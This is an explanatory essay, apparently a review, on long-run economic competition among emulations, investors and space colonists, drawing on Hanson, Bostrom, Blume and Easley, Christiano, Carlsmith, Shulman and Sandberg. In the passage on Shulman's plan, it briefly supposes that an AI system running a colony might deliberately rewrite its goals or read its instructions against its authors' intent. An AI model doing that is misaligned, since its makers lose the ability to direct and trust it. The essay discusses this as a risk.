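Hanson expects humans to earn no wages in the emulation economy. Their share of the world's wealth would shrink, but their total wealth would grow very fast because the economy might double every few weeks. People who owned shares in the companies that lent to emulations would profit from the cheap labour that had replaced them. He therefore advised anyone who might live to see this to move their savings into property and investment funds, and even to sell part of their future wages if they could. This advice is little help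 to people without savings, who he thinks might have to depend on charity.

Hanson expects labour's share of income to rise, while Restrepo expects it to vanish. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from how they classify income. Hanson counts an emulation as a worker that pays for its hardware out of its wages, whereas Restrepo counts whatever computers produce as income from computing power. In both cases, a great deal of the money goes to the people who own the machines.

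Governments could spread that income more widely. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Trammell thinks full automation might even reduce inequality. One reason to tolerate inequality today is that high taxes can discourage productive people from working, but they wouldn't discourage robots. A commenter on his post worried instead that a few owners of capital could gain enough political power to block redistribution. Economic models of wages can't determine whether redistribution will happen, but it could matter more for most people than whether wages rise or fall.

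Hanson's essay recommended taxing emulations and their copies instead of banning them, and paying the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose out. He noted that this means taxing the poor to support the relatively rich, if we count each copy as a person. Transfers to humans are affordable because humans multiply slowly, but equal payments to every copy would lead to the bankruptcy that Bostrom described.

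Owners also have to keep their property. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because investments, welfare payments and charity could replace wages, but he doesn't rule out expropriation or violent revolution. Hanson compares future humans to today's retirees, whom we rarely rob or kill although they no longer work. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because retirees can vote and are the parents of the people who support them.

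### Is a life at subsistence worth living?

An emulation that earns only enough to subsist needn't be hungry or in pain. Hanson's emulations are poor, spending nearly all their income on staying employed, but they don't suffer sickness, exhaustion or dirt. They work perhaps 12 hours a day and spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings, which cost little compared with running a mind. When they are too old to compete, they can retire by running more slowly. Running a mind at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much, so even a poor worker could afford to retire.

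Most work, though, would fall to copies that exist for less than a day. A copy that ends after an eight-hour shift needs only a third of the hardware time of an emulation who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen, and it produces the same output. Hanson expects emulations to see this ending, which we might think of as death, as more like forgetting what happened at a party, and he expects selection to favour those who do.

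Part of his case that such lives are worth living is that there would be an enormous number of emulations, that most of them would find their lives worth living, and that productive people tend to be happier. He also points out that almost all animals that ever lived, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, in effect earned near-subsistence wages. Econlib quotes this passage as one of several that try to calm readers but backfire. The passage does show that such lives have been normal, but not that they were good.

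The views of people who have lived in poverty give little support to Hanson's case. *What do poor people think about poverty?* (Our World in Data, 2017) reports survey data showing that they do not share the romantic view some outsiders have of life on very little. But human poverty usually brings hunger, illness and insecurity, and Hanson's emulations would escape the first two, so the surveys are little evidence about life with every comfort and no money to spare.

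Hanson also argued in his essay that if emulations keep copying themselves, they must prefer several poorer copies to one richer one, just as parents accept the expense of children. But I think an emulation's consent is weak evidence that its life is good, because the process selects for people who say yes. Someone whom investors picked out of thousands for their willingness to accept hard terms might accept terms that nearly anyone else would find unbearable. Hanson mentioned that investors might also use drugs or torture to change people's values, though he did not advocate it and thought ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

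Another objection, from Econlib (2016), is that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. These workers might be quite content, but their lives would have less in them. Hanson bases many of his predictions about emulations, including their friendships, religion and love lives, on how humans usually behave. If employers mostly copied such unusual people, those predictions would be unreliable.

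### Losing minds or losing play

Hanson's emulations are still recognizably human. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", one of Bostrom's two scenarios, competition eventually takes that away too. Emulations begin by buying in skills. Instead of learning arithmetic, for example, an emulation can have its accounts done by a specialized module built from parts of other minds. Emulations go on to hire modules for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so standard parts spread. Some emulations prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

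The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines have experiences that matter, but he worries that no such machines would be left. We don't think of a company as having feelings beyond those of its staff, and a network of modules might have no feelings either.

This might not happen if the parts of a mind have to fit each other closely. A language module might work well only with a particular mathematics module, and the most efficient combination might then be about as complex as a human mind. Hanson leans toward this view, at least for the era he describes, because he thinks the brain's complexity would limit changes to it. He argues that emulations would therefore be unlikely to lose any major human capacity altogether, though they might lose some of their interest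 in art, sex or parenting. But he expects the whole era to last only a year or two by ordinary clocks, so Bostrom's worry about the longer run remains.

In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers remain conscious but lose nearly everything that makes consciousness worth having. Humour, games, friendship and art were useful to our ancestors, or were side effects of traits that were useful. Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect them to stay useful. The best-paid work in the future might be endless, repetitive work on "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

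Competition might preserve play and art if future workers needed to prove their qualities to one another. Many animals put a lot of energy into displays such as the peacock's tail, which is hard to fake because only a healthy bird can maintain it. Human art, jokes and parties may work similarly, by showing off intelligence, wealth or good connections.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that competition would preserve displays worth having. Much display in nature exists to attract mates, which emulations wouldn't need because they can reproduce by copying. Future workers may also have easier ways to prove themselves. Even now, a bank considering a loan would rather see account statements than an expensive watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most showing off unnecessary. Finally, a display can use up resources without being worth anything in itself. At potlatch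 ceremonies in the American Northwest, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

The auditing point seems especially strong for copies, since an employer could look up the records of a million identical workers. Hanson likewise expects emulations to show off less than we do, because they are poorer and know each other better. But art has uses besides display. He also expects work teams to return to ritual, perhaps with more group singing, and an employer might have good reason to pay for that if it kept a team loyal.

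## Which preferences end up controlling resources in a market?

Employers might come to prefer workers who care about little except work, but people who live on their investments have no employer to please. They can spend their money on music, friends or strangers. But what they spend now affects how much they will have later, so over time owners' preferences also affect how much of the wealth they control.

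At any one moment, resources in a market go to whoever bids most. If a choir can pay $900 a month for a hall and a storage company can pay $1,000, the company gets the hall, even if the singers want it far more. A choir with richer members might have outbid the company. Markets therefore serve people's preferences in proportion to how much money they have, and the preferences that count most in a hundred years will be those of whoever is rich by then. Other things being equal, that will be people who saved more, or who better predicted which investments would pay off.

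### From firms to investors

Economists first used this kind of argument to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit, after critics objected that managers lack the information and tools to do so. Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that it doesn't matter whether a firm succeeds through reasoning or luck, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear. Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953, when he wrote that a business that happens to behave as if it were maximizing returns will prosper and acquire the resources to expand, while others will lose theirs. Lawrence Blume and David Easley coined the name "market selection hypothesis" for the general idea that markets move resources toward rational decision-makers. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) recounts this history.

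Alchian made a weaker claim than Friedman. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes Alchian's comparison with a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. Similarly, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, so if none of them has given up everything else for growth, it doesn't have to either.

Competition may not favour profit maximizers when profits are uncertain. In a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends pays out all its cash above a certain level, and a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that keep more cash have some chance of lasting forever. If new firms vary enough in how they behave, nearly all those that survive for a long time will be ones that did not maximize profit. Their extra cash isn't strictly surplus, since they need it to continue, but the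 result suggests that an agent with no reserves competes poorly.

### The survival index

The theory for investors is more exact. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied economies with complete markets, where people can buy a claim to consumption in every possible future circumstance. They proved that a trader's survival there depends only on discount factors and beliefs. The discount factor, β, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a trader gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's.

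A simpler version in *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) assumes that chance events follow the same probabilities every year and that each trader's beliefs stay fixed. Each trader then has a survival index,

s = ln β − Σ p·ln(p/q),

where p is the true probability of an outcome, q is the probability that the trader gives it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the economy "vanishes", which means that the trader's consumption falls toward zero.

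In the proof, traders exchange claims until no further exchange would benefit both sides. Prices then link their marginal utilities, meaning the satisfaction each would get from one more unit of consumption. If one trader's index is lower than another's, the ratio of that trader's marginal utility to the other's grows exponentially, at an average rate equal to the gap between the two indices. Blume and Easley assume that total output never exceeds some limit, so the ratio can keep growing only if the consumption of the trader with the lower index shrinks toward zero. Attitudes to risk may affect how fast this happens, but not which trader it happens to.

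Suppose a fair coin toss determines each year which of two assets pays out. One trader knows the coin is fair, and another thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. Both have logarithmic utility, so an extra unit of consumption is worth half as much to them when they consume twice as much. Traders with this utility spend a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each year and divide the rest between the assets in proportion to the probabilities they believe. If the two start with equal wealth and are equally patient (have the same β), then after 100 tosses, 50 of them heads, the mistaken trader has 11.5% of their combined wealth.

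Patience can make up for the mistake. Believing in 60% heads lowers the mistaken trader's index by about 0.02, while a discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.95 raises it by about 0.03. If the mistaken trader is that much more patient than the other trader, he eventually owns nearly everything, and heads stays overpriced forever.

The index doesn't depend on what people like to buy. Someone who spends 4% of her wealth each year on opera does exactly as well as someone who spends 4% on racehorses. In this model the market removes impatience and error, but a love of music survives if music lovers save.

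### Two investors

Suppose two investors with logarithmic utility each start with wealth of 100 and earn 10% a year. Their discount factors are 0.95 and 0.96, so at the start of each year the less patient investor consumes 5% of their wealth and the more patient one consumes 4%. The less patient investor's wealth grows by 4.5% a year (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045), and the more patient investor's by 5.6%.

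After 100 years, the less patient investor holds about 26% of all wealth, and after 500 years about 0.5%. Yet both consume more every year, and for the first 21 years the less patient one consumes more than the other. The share of all wealth that they consume together falls from 4.5% toward 4%, and it won't fall further unless an even more patient investor enters the market.

But nobody could earn 10% a year for 500 years, because even the less patient investor's consumption would have multiplied more than three billion times. If growth stops, the same preferences lead to a very different life. Suppose instead that each investor owns land that yields 4.5 units of consumption a year, and that total output never changes. The less patient owner wants to consume 5 units in the first year, so he borrows against his land or sells a little of it to the more patient owner, who consumes 4.

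| Years | Less patient investor's share of wealth | His yearly consumption if wealth earns 10% | His yearly consumption if output is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 26% | 408 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 18 billion | 0.06 |

His share of wealth shrinks at the same speed in both cases, but his consumption depends on the rate of return. An investor with logarithmic utility consumes more each year only if the return exceeds 1/β − 1, which is 5.3% for a discount factor β of 0.95. In the economy with fixed output, the interest rate starts at about 4.8% and declines to 4.2%, so his consumption keeps falling.

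Selection therefore doesn't force anyone to subsistence while the economy grows fast enough, but without growth it can bring someone close to it. If the less patient owner needed one unit a year to stay alive, and cared in the same way about anything beyond that, he would gradually sell his land until he had only that one unit a year left.

Even then, nobody has taken anything from him. He could have lived on his 4.5 units forever, but he preferred to have more at the beginning. The outcome is Pareto optimal by the first welfare theorem. This is less comforting if the investor represents a family, since the people who enjoyed the early years are not the ones who live on almost nothing in year 500. A trust that let each generation spend the income but not sell the land would protect later generations, though earlier ones would have less to consume.

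### Two senses of being outcompeted

In the theorem, a trader vanishes when their consumption goes to zero. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) uses a weaker definition, by which a trader becomes extinct when their share of total consumption goes to zero. The two definitions are equivalent if output is fixed, but in a growing economy a trader can become extinct by the weaker definition while still getting richer.

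Bostrom's two senses of "outcompeted", dying out and surviving with a dwindling share, differ in much the same way. He thought even the second would be a disaster, but he also wrote that the aim should be to maximize the total resources of those who live for more than output, and that less appealing agents could be welcome if they increased this total. By that standard, a falling share is bad if rivals take resources that would otherwise have gone to more appealing agents, as they might in a race to settle space, but it is not bad in itself.

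The 10% example is harmless in this respect, because the patient investor's saving doesn't reduce what the other one earns. Bostrom considered whether we could leave the future to this kind of free choice. People today decide for themselves how much to invest and how much to spend on enjoyment, and few of us think the government should tax investment to encourage enjoyment.

He doubted this partly because the faster-growing agents might not respect property. They could seize it by force or get governments to pass laws in their favour. Theft could go both ways, but he expected the more productive side to gain on balance. He was also unsure that values would last. Some people who enjoy life will have heirs who care only about growth, and unless at least as many heirs change in the other direction, the group that enjoys life will shrink even if nobody robs them. If 2% of heirs changed in each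 generation and none changed back, about half of the original group would be gone after 34 generations.

### Where the theorem fails

Rational traders may lose to foolish ones when markets are incomplete, meaning that people can't buy a claim for every circumstance. Blume and Easley describe a case in which some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational traders see that it is a poor investment at that price, so they consume more now instead. This is the right decision given what they want, but they save less than the optimists and eventually vanish from the market.

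Attitudes to risk begin to matter when the economy grows. In Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), which models a growing economy, a trader's survival depends on risk aversion as well as on patience and accuracy. In models of this kind, people who are very averse to risk also care little about having even more once they are rich, so they spend more today if they expect to be richer later. Kogan and colleagues found that, among traders who differ only in their beliefs, those with worse forecasts die out if either total output or relative risk aversion (a standard measure of how much people dislike proportional risks) stays below some limit. Logarithmic utility meets this condition even with endless growth. If relative risk aversion rises without limit as people get richer, two traders can end up with equal shares of consumption even though they disagree more and more.

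The usual models also tie a person's dislike of risk to their willingness to move consumption from one year to another. "Recursive" preferences separate the two, as QuantEcon's online lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains. Borovička (2020) found in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* that, when traders have such preferences, those with less accurate beliefs can dominate the market or coexist with those whose beliefs are more accurate, across a wide range of plausible parameter values.

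When a market has very many traders, the well-informed ones can lose out to uninformed ones who are lucky. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, imagines an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. Each period, a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. Informed traders can see what is in the urn before every draw. Each uninformed trader sticks to a fixed guess about how often red will come up, and together their guesses cover every possibility. If all the traders are less averse to risk than logarithmic utility implies, the informed traders almost certainly lose their money. Each uninformed trader thinks the market is underpricing the outcomes he expects, so he saves more to take advantage of it. Nearly all of them are wrong, but there is always one whose guess turns out to match the draws, and he becomes rich. Prices still become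 accurate despite the informed traders' losses.

Most of these exceptions concern beliefs. In Massari's urn and in the incomplete market, mistaken traders win because their mistakes lead them to save more. Saving is thus a more robust advantage than being right, and someone who saves out of mistaken optimism can do as well as someone who saves out of concern for the future.

### Does patience favour altruists?

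Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, drew a hopeful conclusion from the advantage of patience in a 2013 post, "Why might the future be good?" He argued that competition doesn't favour selfishness, as people often assume it does, because anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has the same reason to survive and gather resources. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to compete for it as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Selection would then favour whoever cares most about the long run, and wishes about one's own near future would lose influence. Christiano thought that what people want for the world in a thousand years is mostly altruistic and not too far from what he wanted himself.

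Christiano had to explain why history doesn't look like this. Animals mostly follow drives and habits and don't plan for distant ends. Human parents can't reliably pass on their values, and a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, whose outlook slowly replaces the founder's. He expected machine intelligence to remove much of this obstacle, because its makers could choose the values of the next generation directly.

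The survival index supports part of this argument. Suppose that altruists own 1% of all wealth and have a discount factor of 0.97, while everyone else's is 0.96. If everyone has logarithmic utility and equally accurate beliefs, the altruists will own half of all wealth after about 440 years and more than 99% after a thousand. But the model counts money that altruists give to hungry people today as consumption, just like money they spend on themselves, so the advantage goes to altruists who delay their giving.

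*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) disputes each step of Christiano's argument. Fanatics may care about the distant future at least as much as altruists do, and Crawford adds them to a model in which groups spread at different rates. Altruists start as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start as 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The altruists' share rises to about a fifth and then falls as the fanatics take over.

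The model shows what would follow from these rates but gives no reason to expect them. Crawford admits it is implausible either that one fanatical group would spread faster than altruists forever or that altruists would always outpace every such group. In another run, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, and each spreads at 0.8 the rest of the time. Some group is always spreading faster than the altruists, yet the altruists come to outnumber the fanatics because each fanatical group averages only 0.92. If fanatical movements tend to boom and collapse, altruists could outgrow them by spreading steadily.

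This objection is about what patient people want, and it assumes that patience wins. Crawford also doubts that patience wins. People who take the future seriously know how badly a drastic step could turn out and that their own values might be mistaken, so they hesitate. Those who think only of the short term may not hesitate, and their decisions can still have very long-lasting effects. One of Crawford's examples is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

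Caution is certainly a handicap if whoever seizes power first controls the future. It is less clearly a handicap in a market, where it may also prevent ruinous bets, as the cash reserves did for Dutta and Radner's firms. Crawford concludes that we are too uncertain to expect the future to be good, which seems fair. Christiano's argument gives a reason to think that selfishness has no built-in advantage in the long run, but it doesn't establish that patient agents will be kind.

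### Giving values up or putting them off

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addressed the same question in a 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?" He distinguishes between who does the work and whose values direct it. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children don't have to be good at fighting. Similarly, humans may be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, but AI systems working for them could still compete perfectly well in pursuit of human values.

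Carlsmith also distinguishes two dangers that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* treats as one. The first is like an arms race, where both sides might prefer to have smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else. Each side has a reason to agree to a limit, and he is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier to keep. The second danger is harder to address. If good values are themselves a handicap, the winners won't want to stop competing.

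Altruistic preferences may not be a handicap in competing for resources. Someone who wants a world full of happy people and someone who wants a world full of paperclips both need resources first, so the altruist can copy whatever the paperclip maker does to get them and act differently only at the end. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. If this holds, competition would make people postpone what they value but not give it up.

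However, copying can also lose money. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, examined an investor who always imitates the most successful trader in the market. If two equally good traders keep overtaking each other, the imitator always switches slightly late and loses a little each time. These losses add up to ruin, even when trading costs nothing. An altruist who could work out the best strategy independently would avoid them.

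Carlsmith worries most about agents who want growth for its own sake, whom he calls locusts. In the two-investor example, a locust would reinvest everything and consume nothing. If the more patient investor started with the same wealth as a locust and still spent 4% a year, his share of their combined wealth would fall below 2% within a century. He could keep up only by never spending anything on what he cares about. He also couldn't strike a deal in which both slowed down, since the locust would have to give up the growth it wants.

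He lists other possible handicaps as well:

- Good people may refuse to lie or steal, or to use methods that cause suffering.
- They may need to protect vulnerable humans, while their rivals have nobody to protect.
- They may spend resources on making sure that their successors share their values.
- They may stop to consider whether a plan is wrong, while others just carry it out.

Carlsmith concedes that he can make the assumption fail by choosing the rival that would be hardest to beat, and that such a rival might never appear. Competitiveness also depends on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. He leaves open whether a world of locusts would be worthless, because they would need high intelligence to build spaceships and fight each other, and consciousness might come with that kind of intelligence. Still, he thinks the best futures would probably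 require a good deal of restraint on competition, despite the danger of giving anyone the power to impose it.

Whether competing well means giving up a value or only postponing it depends a lot on the value. Someone who wants there to be many happy people in the far future can wait, and may even gain by waiting, because investments grow. Feeding people who are hungry now can't be postponed, because they will die. Nor can honesty, since a person who lies for fifty years to get rich has been dishonest for all of them. People can put off rest and friendship for a while, but if they wait too long they will die first, and their heirs may have been raised to do the same. Selection for patience therefore preserves values about how the world eventually turns out better than values about how to live and treat others in the meantime.

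People can keep those other values if they accept slower growth in their wealth. Spending an extra 1% of wealth each year lowers its growth rate by about one percentage point, so a fortune still grows if returns are high enough. In an economy without growth, owners who spend only their income keep what they have. Both groups can live well without saving as much as the most single-minded saver, but only if their property is secure. A family with 0.5% of the world's wealth might live very well as long as the owners of the other 99.5% choose to leave it alone.

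## How much is wasted when resources go to whoever arrives first?

Investors in a market can add to their wealth only by saving, earning a return or trading with a willing seller, but some resources have no seller. Fish in the open sea belong to whoever catches them, and the same might one day be true of stars that nobody has reached. People who want such a resource have a reason to spend money to reach it first, and their combined spending can use up its entire value. Economists call this rent dissipation, where "rent" means the value a resource yields beyond the cost of the labour and equipment needed to exploit it.

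### A fishery that anyone can join

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), the Canadian economist Scott Gordon argued that the sea yields no rent because nobody owns it. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces his theory to the summer of 1951, when he surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. The numbers of lobster traps and fishermen there had grown substantially, but the catch had not risen in years and the fishermen earned little.

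In Gordon's model, the fish population is P = a − bL, where L is the total catch, so more fishing leaves fewer fish. The catch is L = cEP, where E is the amount of fishing, and the cost is qE. Suppose a fishing ground holds 1,000 tonnes of fish with no fishing, and each tonne caught reduces the population by one tonne. Each boat catches 1% of the remaining fish, and running it costs the price of 2.5 tonnes of fish.

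| Boats | Total catch (tonnes) | Catch per boat | Total cost (in tonnes of fish) | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 5.0 | 250 | 250 |
| 200 | 667 | 3.3 | 500 | 167 |
| 300 | 750 | 2.5 | 750 | 0 |

The rent is largest with 100 boats. One more boat would still catch almost 5 tonnes, about twice what it costs to run, so somebody launches it. But it adds only about 2.5 tonnes to the total, because the other boats would have caught the rest. Boats keep arriving until the average boat only just covers its costs. By then, 300 boats are landing 50% more fish than 100 would, at three times the cost.

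These costs include what the crews could earn in other work, so open access does not in itself push anyone to subsistence. Fishermen earn no more than they would elsewhere, which may be very little if there are few other jobs.

Gordon's equations leave out breeding. The biologist Milner Schaefer added it three years later, and in his version too many boats can reduce the total catch, because too few fish are left to reproduce.

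Gordon thought his theory also applied to hunting, trapping and oil. The economist Bishop objected to calling such cases "common property", since communities have managed shared resources successfully since prehistory. The problem arises when nobody can keep others out. Karpoff (2021) similarly attributes the problem to non-exclusive rights of use, which is why tradable fishing quotas are a common remedy.

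### Spending to win a prize

An extra fishing boat catches some fish, but in other races spending only changes who wins. The usual model is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. In it, n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each decides how much to spend. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* defines the probability that a rival who spends x wins as x^R divided by the sum of everyone's x^R. The exponent R measures how strongly spending affects the odds. If R is 1, the contest works like a raffle, and a rival who does 10% of the total spending has a 10% chance of winning.

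In the raffle, a rival that spends x on tickets while the others spend Y in total has an expected gain of V·x/(x + Y) − x, where V is the value of the prize. It gains by buying more tickets until another dollar raises its expected winnings by only one dollar, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If all n rivals are alike, Y is (n − 1)x, so each spends V(n − 1)/n² and together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value.

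For a prize worth 100, two rivals spend 25 each, which uses up half its value. Ten rivals spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and each expects to gain only 1. If entering the contest also costs 1, the tenth rival breaks even and nobody else has a reason to join. The ten then spend 90 on the contest and 10 on entering it, so free entry uses up the whole prize, as it does in the fishery.

This formula assumes that R is 1 and that the rivals are equally able, value the prize equally, don't mind risk and commit their money at the same time. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives total spending as R(n − 1)/n of the prize, up to the whole prize. With R at ½, ten rivals would spend 45% of the prize. With R at 2 or more, even two rivals would on average spend its full value.

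Timing also affects how much is wasted. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that a small number of rivals can spend almost as much as the prize is worth if they choose their spending one after another. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected spending in a series of battles always stays below the value of the prize, though the upper limit approaches that value as the contest's minimum length increases.

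Rivals may even spend more than the prize is worth. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) finds that this can happen with large prizes when the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort, while small prizes keep most of their value. People would stay out if they foresaw such a loss and were free to avoid it, but they don't always foresee it. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites many laboratory experiments in which players spent more than the theory predicts. In an early one, by Millner and Pratt in 1989, players spent an average of 56% of the prize, compared with a predicted 50%.

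Contests like these waste the value of the prize, but they don't necessarily reduce what the rivals already own. Rivals who calculate correctly are on average no worse off than if the prize had never existed. A race would bring everyone to bare subsistence only if the rivals lived off the prizes and needed each one to fund the next race.

### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a race of this kind in space. Colonists send out "seeds", which could be small machines, to "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands safely starts a colony, which uses its oasis's resources to grow and then launch seeds of its own. Hanson assumed that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis from light-years away, so whoever lands first owns it. Colonists choose how long to grow before launching, how many seeds to send, how far and how fast to send them, and how tough to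 make them.

Hanson assumed that colonists want different things, that each colony can act on its own preferences, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to work. He didn't assume that colonists want to go fast, but after many generations, those at the leading edge must come from a line that has kept up the highest sustainable average speed, because every slower line has fallen behind.

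Suppose a colony launches N seeds, and on average one in A survives the journey. At the leading edge, where every oasis ahead is still free, the number of colonies multiplies by G = N/A in each generation. At a stable leading edge, G is exactly 1. A line with a lower G dies out, and one with a higher G could go faster by giving up some growth, so it can't be the fastest possible.

Suppose that colonies grow for 100 years and then launch 2,000 seeds at a tenth of the speed of light toward oases ten light-years away. If one seed in 1,000 survives, G is 2, and the colonists advance ten light-years every 200 years. If a colony's capacity to make seeds doubles every ten years, a line of colonies that each launch after 90 years sends only 1,000 seeds per colony. Its G is 1, so it no longer grows in number, but it advances ten light-years every 190 years. After 20,000 years, it is more than 50 light-years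 ahead and gets first choice of new oases.

Colonies at the edge thus put all their growth into the race, and on average only one seed from each survives to found another colony. Most of what they build is lost on the way. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the danger at every point along the route would raise the odds to one in a million. It would be worth using up to a million times as many resources on each seed to make it tough enough to halve the danger.

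Selection also makes these colonists willing to wait indefinitely for an investment whose returns keep up with the advancing wave, but they discount anything that falls behind it. A concert hall at an oasis the wave has already passed is worth nothing to them unless it helps to launch seeds.

Hanson's colonists ignore anything they can't exploit quickly, and he compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves thick tree trunks standing. He doesn't estimate what share of all resources the race would consume, but a colony that stayed at a star like the Sun for 1,000 years and used all its light would consume about a ten-millionth of the light the star gives off in its lifetime. The loss would be much greater if colonists could quickly turn the star's matter into energy.

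Other settlers might later use what remained. Hanson considered slower waves of colonists with different preferences but left a proper analysis for future work. A wave moving at 79% of the fastest wave's speed would reach about half the volume that the fastest wave would in the same time.

### Racing first and settling later

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term future, argued in 2012 that settlers with goals besides expansion could keep up with the fastest. He imagined two civilizations that start expanding at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives, while the "Locusts" only want to expand as quickly as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand as fast as the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start creating good lives. Shulman's argument is close to the strategy-stealing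 assumption that Carlsmith discussed.

Carrying instructions about what to do after the race would barely slow a probe. Any probe that can copy itself needs an AI program, detailed maps of the sky and a huge library of technical knowledge. The instructions might increase this data by one part in a billion, and the data would be only a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman suggested that the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind, a delay of less than four days at close to the speed of light. Collisions and the uneven spacing of stars would affect the race far more.

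In an endless universe, even this handicap would eventually let the faster probes win. After a trillion trillion light-years, the slower probes would be a trillion light-years behind, and the faster ones would have surrounded them. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, so probes can only ever reach those within some billions of light-years, which limits the distance over which selection can favor faster probes.

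Hanson replied that the plan would work if the settlers were patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else at first and to use their oases only once the oases had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He added that this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

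Hanson had already allowed for something similar in an earlier book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. Colonists can stay competitive for a long time while occasionally diverting a tiny fraction of the resources at oases far behind the frontier. If a few of them stay at even a small number of oases, their descendants can soon fill the whole region. The region's character long after the colonization wave has passed then depends mostly on who chose to stay, and competition selects only weakly against that choice. Hanson gave his overall picture at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

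Commenters on Shulman's argument raised two problems with the plan. The probes' instructions might change from one generation to the next, and settlers might have to spend everything they owned defending what they had claimed.

Shulman expected changes to be far rarer than in biology, because computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct mistakes. If each of three copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a particular point, the chance that two of them are wrong there is about three in a trillion. Comparing copies protects the instructions from random damage, but it helps less if the AI system in charge of an oasis deliberately rewrites its goals or reads the old instructions in a way their authors never intended.

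The number of generations also affects how many lines keep their original goals. Suppose one line in a billion loses those goals in each generation and never recovers them. If settlers cross ten billion light-years in ten-light-year hops, there are a billion generations, and about 63% of lines lose their goals. If they make ten long jumps between galaxies, almost none do. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, contrasts Hanson's many short hops with an earlier model of his own, in which a civilization sends probes directly from one solar system to every galaxy it can reach.

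### How much would speed cost?

Sandberg also calculated how fast probes could travel in such a race. If a civilization can turn matter into energy perfectly, makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Using half the resources for launch energy gives 87% of the speed of light, using 90% gives 99.5%, and using 99% gives 99.995%.

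These small differences could still determine who arrives first. Over a million light-years, a probe at 99.995% of the speed of light arrives about 5,000 years ahead of one at 99.5%. Speed is also limited by dust, which hits a faster probe harder, and by the thin gas between stars, which heats it. Sandberg estimates that a solid cube one metre across reaches the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light, although a long, thin probe can go faster.

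Sandberg calculates that one solar system's worth of matter would be enough to send 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of the 10¹⁵ destinations in a supercluster of galaxies, at about 96% of the speed of light. Because this is a tiny part of what the racers could gain, he concludes that speed alone would not waste a significant share of the resources in space.

He makes an exception for rivals who have all reached the speed limit. They may send huge numbers of probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one of theirs arrives first. This is much like a Tullock contest with an R of 1. If two rivals own half a galaxy each and compete in this way for a second galaxy, each spends a quarter of a galaxy, and together they end up with one and a half galaxies instead of two.

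Now suppose the prize is a thousand galaxies. Each rival would spend 250 galaxies to win it, but has only half a galaxy and spends all of it. The rivals lose everything they own, yet this wastes only 0.1% of the total. Similarly, Hanson's colonies could spend all their growth on the race and still leave most of the prize intact. The losses would be much larger if they had to spend each galaxy they won on another contest over a prize of similar size.

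### Does arriving first settle who owns it?

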